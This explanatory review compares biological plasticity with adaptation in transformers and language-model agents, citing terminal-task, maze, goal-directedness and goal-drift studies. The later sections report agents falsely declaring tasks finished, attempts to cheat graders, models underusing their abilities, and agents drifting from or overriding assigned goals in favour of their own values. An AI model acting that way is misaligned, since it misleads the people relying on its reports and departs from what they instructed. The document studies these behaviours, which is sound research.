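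In machine learning, "learning rate" normally means the size of a single update to the weights. Rago and colleagues use it for something closer to the size of the updates multiplied by the number of updates between one change and the next. Giannakakis and colleagues use it for how fast an agent learns during its own life. A high learning rate in their sense is a form of plasticity, whereas a high rate in Rago and colleagues' sense tends to remove plasticity.

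The simulation indirectly suggests that the order of training data matters as well as its variety. A model trained for a long time on one condition before moving to the next may refit to each new one, while a model trained on a shuffled mixture is more likely to learn how the best response depends on the cue. Rago and colleagues make a similar comparison with learning systems that overfit to the last example they received.

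The most doubtful assumption is that plasticity carries a penalty. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that studies of real organisms rarely find one, and they included it partly to make plasticity harder to evolve. Without it, they expect populations to reach the best slope at any rate of change. They argue that unreliable cues would have much the same effect as the penalty.

The evolved line also gives the right trait for cue values the population has never encountered, but only because the best trait value still follows 6 − 2C there. If that relationship changed outside the familiar range, the same plasticity would become harmful.

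### General rules and quick fixes

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, simulated gene networks that produced insect-like bodies from four parts, such as wings and antennae, each of which could take either of two useful forms. They chose a class of eight related bodies and selected for three of them in turn. They then started the evolved networks from random gene activity and recorded which bodies developed. A network that had captured the general pattern would produce all eight bodies, while one that had learned a narrower solution would produce only those already selected for.

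Switching targets every two generations produced a single compromise body that matched none of the three targets. Switching every four million generations produced only the first target. When the targets switched every 40,000 generations, the networks produced all three and, less often, three other members of the class. No rate of switching produced all eight members.

The networks produced the whole class only when Kouvaris and colleagues added a penalty that favoured fewer connections. Machine-learning researchers use the same penalty, called L1 regularisation, to reduce memorisation. Adding noise to the targets, or penalising strong connections more than weak ones, helped less. Too large a penalty stopped the networks from learning anything useful.

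Without these measures, the networks at first improved on the three targets and the rest of the class. Later they kept improving on the three targets but got worse on the others. Kouvaris and colleagues compare this with overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that make it perform worse on new ones.

Fast switching produced plasticity in Rago and colleagues' simulation but a poor compromise in this one, probably because these networks received no cue indicating the current target and so could not develop a different body for each. Variety in training doesn't produce an appropriate flexible response if the learner has no information about which condition it is in.

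In *How to fit in*, Brun-Usan, Thies and Watson (2020) simulated cells that had to turn a gene on or off in response to a combination of signals. Three signals, each present or absent, make eight combinations, so a cell's reaction norm is a table of eight responses, one for each combination. Brun-Usan and colleagues selected cells for their responses to some of the combinations and tested them on the rest.

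The cells filled in the missing entries better than chance when the correct rule was simple, and worse than chance when it was complex. The simplest rules copy a single signal. The most complex include "on if exactly one of these two signals is present", where neither signal is informative alone. The advantage over chance was greatest when the cells had experienced half of the table.

The cells succeeded because their networks were biased towards simple rules. Brun-Usan and colleagues generated about 100,000 random networks and found that most did not respond to the signals. Among those that did, complex responses were about a tenth as common as simple ones. Penalising connections strengthened this bias, which made the cells more accurate on simple rules and less accurate on complex ones.

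A bias towards simplicity thus helps only if the intended rule is simple. In the maze example from the first section, "go to red things" may be simpler than "go to doors", and a penalty on complexity could then favour the wrong goal.

### Prompts and weights in small transformers

Ku and colleagues tested the biological rule on transformers, with in-context learning standing in for plasticity and in-weight learning for genetic evolution. They trained four-layer networks on two tasks, varying how quickly the task changed during training and how reliable the prompt was. They tested 273 combinations of settings, with three random seeds for each.

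In the sinusoid task, the model had to predict a point on the wave

y = A sin(x + φ)

where A is the wave's height and φ its horizontal shift. The prompt contained ten points from the current wave. Ku and colleagues made this cue less reliable by adding random noise to the points. They controlled stability with a number α between 0 and 1. At each training step, the new values of A and φ were α times the old values plus (1 − α) times a fresh random draw. The wave changed completely at every step when α was 0 and never changed when α was 1.

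The other task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each of 1,623 characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt contained two labelled images, one of which showed the same character as the image the model had to label. The model could copy that image's label or use the one it had learned in training. Each label in the prompt was correct with probability ρ, which ranged from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1. At each training step, every character kept its hidden label with probability γ and otherwise switched to the other label. Stability was defined as α = 2γ − 1.

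To find out which strategy a model preferred, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts that conflicted with its current training task. They calculated two errors. E_ICL was the model's error if the prompt was right, and E_IWL was its error if the training task was right. The preference score was

S_ICL = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

A model with an error of 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the stored answer scores 0.9, so it relies mostly on the prompt. A model that relies only on its weights scores close to 0. A score of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the model could be blending the two answers or matching both equally badly.

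The results mostly followed the biological rule. As the environment became almost perfectly stable, the models' preference for the prompt dropped sharply in both tasks. When the environment changed quickly, the models relied heavily on the prompt if it was reliable. In Omniglot, the prompt's reliability mattered most at every stability level below about 0.95.

The Omniglot task's setup makes that threshold plausible. Each training step used 128 examples, so a given character came up for labelling about once every 13 steps. At α = 0.95, a label that was correct 13 steps ago is still correct only about 76% of the time, so even a model with a perfect memory would be more accurate if it copied labels from prompts that are right 90% of the time.

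The sinusoid result is harder to interpret because the formula for stability also affects variety. Averaging old values with new ones keeps the waves close to the middle of their range. At α = 0.8, the standard deviations of the height and shift are about a third of those at α = 0. This makes a single stored wave a better guess, even apart from the slower change. The models may also have relied less on the test prompts because these still came from the full range and were unfamiliar. Omniglot does not have this problem, since about half the characters have each label at any level of stability.

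The Omniglot experiments produced one exception to the biological rule. When the prompt was always right and the labels never changed, the models still relied much more on the prompt than on memorised labels. Biologists would expect selection to remove plasticity in such a stable environment, because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the prompt may take a transformer almost no resources, or that memorising 1,623 labels may be too hard to be worthwhile when copying from the prompt works perfectly.

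Sensitivity to a prompt, like the growth of a *Daphnia* helmet, is not necessarily adaptive optimisation. A model that copies the label beside a matching character will copy a false label as readily as a true one. Its answers also don't affect what happens next, so it has no link between its actions and their results to track. The study shows which training conditions make a model sensitive to its prompt, but not which make it sensitive to the results of its actions.

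### Which strategy comes first

In Omniglot with constant labels, the models relied on the prompt early in training and gradually shifted to their weights. In the sinusoid task with α at 0.8, they did the reverse: they first relied on their weights and later switched to the prompt, especially when the prompt was reliable.

Ku and colleagues explain this by how hard each strategy is to learn. In Omniglot, using the prompt requires only finding the matching character and copying its label, while using the weights requires memorising a label for every character. In the sinusoid task, a single wave is easy to store in the weights, but calculating a new one from ten points is difficult.

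They measured difficulty with a quantity called prequential codelength:

L = −Σ log P(y_t | x_t; θ_{t−1})

Here θ_{t−1} stands for the weights after training on everything before example t. The formula adds up how badly the model predicts each answer before training on it, so a strategy that the model learns quickly has a low total. Ku and colleagues measured each strategy alone under conditions that strongly favoured it, using a constantly changing task with perfect prompts for in-context learning and a fixed task with uninformative prompts for in-weight learning. In-context learning had the lower total in Omniglot, and in-weight learning had the lower total in the sinusoid task. In both cases, the models first adopted the strategy with the lower total.

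In a further experiment, Ku and colleagues changed the difficulty directly by reducing the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to as few as 100, with α at 0.999 and prompts that were right 95% of the time. The number of random examples needed to see every character grows roughly as N log N, where N is the number of characters. That is about 12,000 examples for 1,623 characters and about 460 for 100.

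With the full set, the models relied mainly on the prompt throughout. With 100 characters, they first relied on their weights, scoring below 0.2, and later switched to the prompt. Although this setting was stable, each label still changed about once every 2,000 steps, or 25 times during training. The models therefore had to keep relearning their stored answers, while copying from the prompt kept working.

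This is stronger evidence than the comparison between tasks, because sinusoids and characters differ in many ways besides difficulty. It also means that a model's flexibility can depend on when its training stops, so a developer who tested one of these models early could reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested it at the end.

### Genetic assimilation and the fading of in-context learning

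Ku and colleagues compare the shift from prompt to weights with genetic assimilation, which Waddington demonstrated in fruit flies. Waddington exposed fly pupae to a heat shock, and some developed into adults with a gap in their wing veins, a trait called crossveinless. He bred only from these flies and repeated the procedure each generation. Ng and Kinjo (2022) recount in *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution* that after some 20 generations, the trait appeared whether or not the pupae had been heated.

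Heat revealed which flies were genetically inclined to develop the trait, and breeding from them strengthened that inclination until the trait appeared without heat. The flies did not inherit the effects of the heat itself. Later, *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* repeated the selection with an extra-vein trait, heating pupae to 40°C for four hours. It included unheated, unselected lines for comparison, which helps separate the effects of selection from changes that would have happened anyway.

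In the transformer version, a model at first needs its prompt to answer correctly. Training on unchanging labels then stores the answers in its weights, and the prompt loses its influence. Researchers call this the transience of in-context learning. They detect it by repeatedly testing a model during training on questions it can answer only from the prompt. Accuracy on these questions rises and then falls, even as the model continues to do well on its training task.

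In-context learning fades only if the model has something it can memorise. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) used a new set of classes for every prompt in its main experiments, or about 410 million sets over training. No model of the kind it trained could memorise them all, so studying this fading, known as transience, required a different set-up.

The comparison with flies suggests that in-context learning fades because plasticity has a drawback, but *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the fading without assuming one. When the number of training tasks is limited, memorising them fits the training data best. A model moving towards that solution first learns a simplified version of it, which happens to work on new tasks as well. With more training, the model fits the training tasks more exactly and loses its ability to handle new ones. The gene networks of Kouvaris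 and colleagues went through the same two stages.

On this account, stopping training early could preserve flexibility, much as a rat's responses may become habitual only after long training. But this may not hold generally, because the sinusoid models relied more on their prompts after more training.

Ng and Kinjo define genetic accommodation as any adaptive genetic change in how the environment regulates a trait. Such a change can remove the environment's influence, which is called assimilation, or it can make the trait more plastic. The sinusoid models' change during training resembles the second kind.

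Assimilation may also be only apparent. *Rapid Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity and Shifting Thresholds of Genetic Assimilation* describes nematode worms that researchers selected for surviving heat. The worms' ancestors survived a heat shock better if they had grown up in warm conditions. The selected worms appeared to have lost this dependence when tested at the temperature used for selection, but it returned at higher temperatures, where they seemed even more plastic than their ancestors. Similarly, a model that ignores its prompt on familiar questions may still depend on it for harder ones.

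### Making a prompted behaviour permanent

In 2026, several groups deliberately made prompt-dependent behaviour persist without the prompt. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest parallel with assimilation in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*. They started with a version of the language model Qwen3 that had learned to reason step by step before answering. Such reasoning helps with mathematics but can hurt on simple factual questions, where long reasoning brings in unverified information.

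Mao and colleagues made the model begin its reasoning with the first few words of a direct answer from another model. As few as three tokens (words or parts of words) could change what followed. The median response length on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 1,128 tokens to 477, and accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.7%. The weights stayed the same, so the change was plasticity in the biological sense.

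They then used token-conditioned reinforcement learning to make the change permanent. During training, the model produced some answers with the borrowed opening and some without. Training made correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely, whichever way they began. As the model learned from successful direct answers, it began to produce them without the opening. After training, it scored 28.3% on SimpleQA with no opening supplied.

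Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions reached 23.6%, so the borrowed openings account for at most the remaining 4.7 percentage points of that gain. Adding a written instruction to reason according to the difficulty of the question worked less well, at 21.1%, and the instruction had less and less effect on the model's behaviour as training went on.

The final behaviour also went beyond what the openings had induced. The model learned to answer directly and then, on difficult questions, to propose and reconsider alternatives. Its approach to mathematics hardly changed, and its score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 80.5% to 81.5%. The model no longer needed the openings, but its behaviour still depended on the type of question. This makes genetic accommodation a closer parallel than assimilation, although Mao and colleagues compare their model to a chameleon and do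 not discuss either process.

Other methods apply the same idea to agents that receive written instructions for particular skills. *SKILL0* (2026) starts reinforcement learning with the instructions in the prompt and gradually moves the skills into the weights. *SIRI* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the instructions, and the student learns to take the same actions without them. The student copies only successful attempts where the instructions improved the result, much as Waddington bred only from flies that showed the trait.

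*AutoMaster* (2026) found that students did better when they trained with the instructions that had guided the teacher, even though they later worked without them. Compared with students trained on identical demonstrations without the instructions, they scored 2.15 to 4.01 percentage points higher across all six settings. The instructions may have helped students learn when each action was appropriate, as well as what the action was.

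*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models with more context lowered accuracy in four of five models when no context was given. In all five, it widened the gap between accuracy with supporting context and accuracy with conflicting context. The models had become more dependent on what their prompts contained, as the biological rule would predict if context had been a reliable cue in training. The *AutoMaster* instructions explained how to act, so they may have taught something that remained useful after they were removed.

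### Where the analogy fails

Ku and colleagues chose tasks much simpler than the language that large models learn from, and they leave it to future work to check whether the same principles hold in more complex settings. Their analogy covers only function, and the mechanisms differ in ways that could affect the results.

Mutations are random and selection keeps the helpful ones, whereas training calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. Brun-Usan and colleagues make the same point about gene networks and neural networks, but argue that evolution and learning can still be equivalent at a more abstract level. Another difference is that an animal may have to maintain sense organs and growth pathways to be plastic, while a transformer processes its prompt whether or not it uses the information. This may be why constant labels and perfect prompts did not make the Omniglot models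 lose in-context learning.

Plasticity may also help evolution by keeping organisms alive in a new environment until genetic adaptations evolve, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. Ku and colleagues ask whether early in-context learning similarly helps a transformer store difficult skills in its weights, but they do not test this.

Each small transformer learned one task from scratch in an environment with a single level of stability. A frontier language model learns from text in which some information hardly ever changes, such as the boiling point of water, and some differs in every document, such as the name of a story's main character. One would expect the model to store the stable information and read the rest from its prompt, so it would have no single level of flexibility to measure. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, with rewards and stopping points that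 Ku and colleagues did not include in their experiments.

The experiments also cannot show how much training variety a frontier model would need to respond to the consequences of its actions. Varied training could teach a model to recognise more cues without teaching it to check whether its actions still work. Studies that train agents on altered environments, where actions do have consequences, address this question more directly.

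## How language-model agents respond to changed environments

A direct way to tell an adaptive optimiser from a learned heuristic is to find a task the agent can do, break something its method relies on, and give it the task again.

*When Successful Strategies Fail*, from September 2026, applies this test to language models that type commands into a computer's terminal. In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, then train and register a small statistical model. Agents usually start the server with `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. The researchers changed `nohup` so that it would not launch the server, although starting the server directly still worked. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle and finished the task without it. In another, it kept issuing commands that contained `nohup`, and failed.

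### How the researchers built the tests

A random change to a computer may not affect the agent's method, or may make the task impossible. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.5 design each change around a method that had already worked:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The task stays in the set only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reviews the attempts and lists what they took for granted. An assumption may concern what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do or how the computer responds to commands.
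3. GPT-5.5 alters the computer so that one assumption no longer holds, and writes a new reference solution. The instructions and the grading criteria stay the same, and the instructions do not mention the change.
4. The new reference solution must pass, and the original one must fail.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times and must succeed at least once. The researchers discard the task if any success shows no sign of adaptation, or if any attempt tries to cheat the grader.

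The pairs of original and changed tasks came from three collections, with 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 rated how plausibly each change could arise in practice, and gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5.

Because these steps remove harmless changes, the results measure how agents cope once their method has failed, not how often ordinary software updates make it fail. The selection may also favour GPT-5.5 because it had solved every changed task at least once, although the changes targeted its own assumptions. The changes were relevant to other models too, since at least 90% of attempts at the changed tasks involved the altered component for every model and benchmark.

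### The adaptation gap

The researchers compare an agent's success rate in three conditions: the original task (P_base), the changed task (P_novel), and the changed task with instructions that disclose the change but not how to deal with it (P_disc). They then calculate

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on the original tasks, 60% on the changed ones and 81% when told about the change, its adaptation gap is 30 percentage points and its disclosure gain is 21. Disclosure therefore restores 70% of the lost performance, a recovery fraction of 0.7.

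Seven models made five attempts at each task. The table gives their percentage success rates on the original tasks, then on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
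| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |

On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5's adaptation gap is 97.0 − 74.5 = 22.5 points. This figure is hard to interpret without the base performance, because a model that solves few of the original tasks can only have a small gap. On TB-Lite, GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3 have almost the same gap, at 21.5 and 22.1 points, but GPT-5.5 lost 23% of its successes and Mistral-Large-3 lost 68%.

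Base performance doesn't reliably predict adaptation either. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but scored 12 points lower than it on the changed ones. The two models' reaction norms cross, so a ranking of models under familiar conditions can reverse under new ones.

More time to think helped some of these models, as it helps people override habits. Moving GPT-5.4-mini from low to high reasoning effort raised its success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, but raised its success on the original tasks by only 9 points. GPT-OSS-120B also improved on the changed tasks, from 22.2% to 35.3%, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

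### Whether the agents noticed the change

On Endless Terminals, telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. The records of their attempts show that many had seen evidence of the change, even though the recovery by itself suggests that they mostly failed because they did not know what had changed.

GPT-5.5 labelled each step of the attempts on changed tasks. An agent recognised the change if it treated the evidence as unexpected, diagnosed it if it identified the cause well enough to fix it, and revised its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

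GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 seem to have failed for different reasons. GPT-5.5 did not recognise the change in about 19% of attempts, and recognised it but did not get past it in only about 3%, so most of its failures came from not noticing the change. Grok-4.20 recognised the change but did not get past it in about 33% of attempts, so failure to notice explains a much smaller share of its failures.

The recovery fraction cannot be used to make this distinction, because an agent that receives a notice learns more than the fact that something has changed. It also receives much of the diagnosis, and it receives this before it has committed to a method.

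Grok-4.20 was also the most likely to repeat a failed approach, doing so at least once in 40.7% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one repetition, Grok-4.20's next step was another repetition 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Mistral-Large-3 more often gave up, and in 31% of attempts it declared the task finished straight after a step that had failed or only partly worked.

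Every model succeeded more often when it diagnosed the problem before revising its strategy. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded 57% of the time with a diagnosis and 16% without one. Some of this difference may arise because problems that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

A broken command usually produces an error message, but other changes are less obvious. *AdaExploreBench* (October 2026) tests whether agents can work out how an environment behaves and then recognise changes in it. Agents gave identical assessments before and after a change in 36.3% of the relevant episodes, and GPT-6-Luna, a newer model than any in the terminal study, did so in 65.6%. The agents' accounts of their environments were mostly correct but incomplete, so they could easily miss a change in a factor they had overlooked.

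Agents also ignore unexpected information that would help them. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) reports tests in environments that contained the solution to the task. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, another benchmark, they saw documentation for a command that would return the complete solution in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

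Engländer concludes that agents use the environment to find information they expect, but not to revise their strategy. But a model might also leave a ready-made answer unused because it treats using the answer as cheating, so these results are weaker evidence of rigidity than an agent repeating a command that has just failed.

### Training on altered environments

The previous section left open whether varied training makes agents respond to the results of their actions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The paper mostly used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at each task and favours the more successful ones. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks. One had only original tasks, while in two others half the tasks were changed versions. None of the test tasks appeared in training.

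The last column below is a calculation from the published success rates on Endless Terminals.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| GRPO, half changed, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
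| GRPO, half changed, paired with their originals | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |

Training with GRPO on the original tasks widened the adaptation gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points. However, the success rate on changed tasks stayed at 20% of the rate on the original tasks, so the model had become more competent without becoming more or less adaptable. Including changed tasks in training raised that ratio to about half, with little effect on original performance.

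ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. Without training on any changed tasks, the model kept almost twice as large a share of its success rate when tasks changed. This may be because a model that predicts the results of its commands can better tell when something has gone wrong, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

The improvement from training on changed tasks carried over to TB-Lite, but success rates there were low. Success on its changed tasks was 2.7% after training on original tasks and 5.0% after training on paired tasks. The same pipeline produced the changes for training and testing, so a model may have learned common faults and how to fix them. These tests cannot fully distinguish that from a general ability to adapt.

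Making the model label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying also helped. A model trained on the paired tasks with these labels succeeded on 37.9% of changed tasks, up from 29.5%.

The researchers then rewarded the behaviour they had seen in successful agents. One reward favoured new fixes that followed a failure and a step labelled as diagnosis or revision. After this training, the model showed more of the outward signs of adaptation without adapting better. It followed 88.2% of failures with a step with one of these labels within two commands, up from 31.5%, but the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%.

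### A grid-world agent and a useless key

The terminal tasks are too complicated for an experimenter to work out the best action at each step. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a much simpler setting, in which GPT-OSS-20B moves through a maze one square at a time towards a marked goal. The model receives the whole maze as text, and the researchers can calculate every best move.

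The first tests changed each maze in ways that left its difficulty the same: reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, swapping its rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of mazes, none of these changes made a significant difference to the agent's performance.

This result is evidence that the agent wasn't following a simple rule such as "go right and down", which would fail after a rotation. It doesn't show that the agent was planning, because the rule "move towards the goal unless a wall is in the way" would work equally well in a rotated maze. None of the changes altered the effect of each move.

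The researchers then added a key and a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would take each route about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical maze without the key.

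The key still attracted the agent when it was no longer useful, much as in the Keys and Chests experiment described in a later section. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed. Its instructions were to take the shortest route and to fetch a key if a door blocked the path, which gave the agent no reason to fetch a key when there was no door. But the prompt also spent several sentences on keys and doors, which may have made the key seem important. Repeating the test without that explanation would help separate the two influences.

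### What the agent's activations contained

An agent may make a wrong move because it represents the maze incorrectly. To investigate this, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activity. Given the activity and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square was open or held a wall, the agent or the goal.

Probes showed that the model's activity contained a rough map of the maze. A non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time, reaching 75.7% on 11 by 11 mazes, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. The non-linear probe located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but was less accurate at finding walls.

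On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the map the probe recovered. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right on the recovered map. The researchers conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The 57.9% figure is less impressive than it looks, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in an open maze, and a random move would therefore often be right too.

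The model's activity also contained information about its coming moves. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% by guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. The map and the longer plans became harder to decode after reasoning.

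A probe can find information that a network does not use. The researchers therefore replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing it in one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 trials, while replacing it in every layer always did. This suggests that the information behind the choice is spread across layers, but it does not show whether the model uses the particular map that the probes found to choose its moves.

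### Ability and the use of ability

To allow for limited ability as a cause of failure, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R_c is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model builds 16.2 cm on average. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6. A model with little ability can still score 1 if it uses that ability fully. The maximum entropy measure described earlier does not adjust for ability.

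Everitt and colleagues estimated R_c by testing each part of a task separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement contained random error. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded how far off its estimates were. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

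In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

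Lack of ability cannot explain this pattern, because the models had estimated heights better when that was their only task. Everitt and colleagues also found that the larger tasks' greater length did not explain it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed well below its abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait.

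A low score still does not establish that a model relies on a learned heuristic. The model might have a fixed routine of measuring each block once, but it might also be weighing the task against another goal, such as keeping its answers short, which Everitt and colleagues note developers may have trained models to do. As with the maximum entropy measure, a high score in one set of conditions doesn't rule out a heuristic either.

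### Goal drift

An agent's instructions may also require it to change its behaviour at a later stage. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In one experiment, the instructions set a lasting goal of minimising carbon emissions but told the agent to maximise profit until the fund met a target. After that, the agent had to buy low-emission shares and sell the high-emission ones.

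Each tested agent's drift score compared it with an agent that had pursued the lasting goal from the start. If the comparison agent put 80% of its available money into suitable shares and the tested agent put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2. A separate score measured failure to sell unsuitable shares.

All four models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold. Every model failed to sell shares more often than it bought the wrong ones.

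Distance from the original instructions does not seem to explain most of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The more of these replies the conversation contained, the more the agents failed to act on their goal afterwards, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

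If that explanation is right, an agent can form something like a habit within one conversation, without any change to its weights. This resembles the behaviour of the rats that kept pressing a lever after long training, although Arike and colleagues do not make this comparison.

Newer models resist goal drift better than older ones, but some still continue drift that another model began. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in the same simulated fund. When messages pressed the agents to abandon profit for environmental goals, none of these models drifted beyond minor fluctuations in 30 rounds. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5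 mini returned to the assigned goal.

In the hardest version, which combined a long temporary goal with a takeover from GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in full. Most other models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but did not sell the shares they had inherited. Results differed in a simulated emergency department, where most models recovered fully after a takeover.

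### Unclear instructions and competing values

Some apparent drift came from ambiguous instructions. Menon and colleagues tested agents with and without an explicit instruction to use the whole budget, including shares already held. GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently only with the explicit instruction. The other models' behaviour changed little, so ambiguity explains some failures but not most.

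Agents may also depart from an instruction because it conflicts with values they learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming tasks. The instructions favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite. When the instructions favoured speed, GPT-5 mini followed them every time at first but broke them every time by the ninth task. When the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it rarely broke the instructions.

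A tendency to repeat earlier behaviour cannot explain this difference, because it would have kept GPT-5 mini following the instructions in both cases. The model behaved more like an agent pursuing its own goal of secure code. It may also have taken some comments for new instructions, because the strongest ones looked like official compliance notices. An observer who recorded only whether the agent followed its original instructions could mistake either response for a failure to adapt.

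### When a failure points to a heuristic

A failure to adapt is good evidence of a learned heuristic if the agent knew about the change, could have acted differently and had clear instructions. Some of the attempts in *When Successful Strategies Fail* come close to meeting all three conditions. In one task, GPT-5.4-mini had to pack two log files into an archive without a folder prefix, but a hidden setting added `raw/`. In one attempt, the model saw the prefix, suspected an inherited setting, removed it and succeeded. In another, it saw the prefix, repeated the same command and stopped with the archive still wrong.

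Kimi-2.6 behaved similarly when it had to restore an updated biography to a website using Git, a program that tracks versions of files. The researchers had set Git to keep the old biography automatically and mark the conflict as resolved. In two attempts, Kimi-2.6 read the file and recognised that it contained the old text. In one, it went back for the update. In the other, it relied on Git's message that the conflict was resolved, which is normally a reliable cue, and declared the work finished despite what it had read in the file.

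In both examples, the same weights produced adaptive behaviour in one attempt and rigid behaviour in the next. Calling the model an adaptive optimiser or a set of heuristics would hide this variation. A single recovery shows that a model can adapt, but an experimenter needs repeated attempts to find out how often it does.

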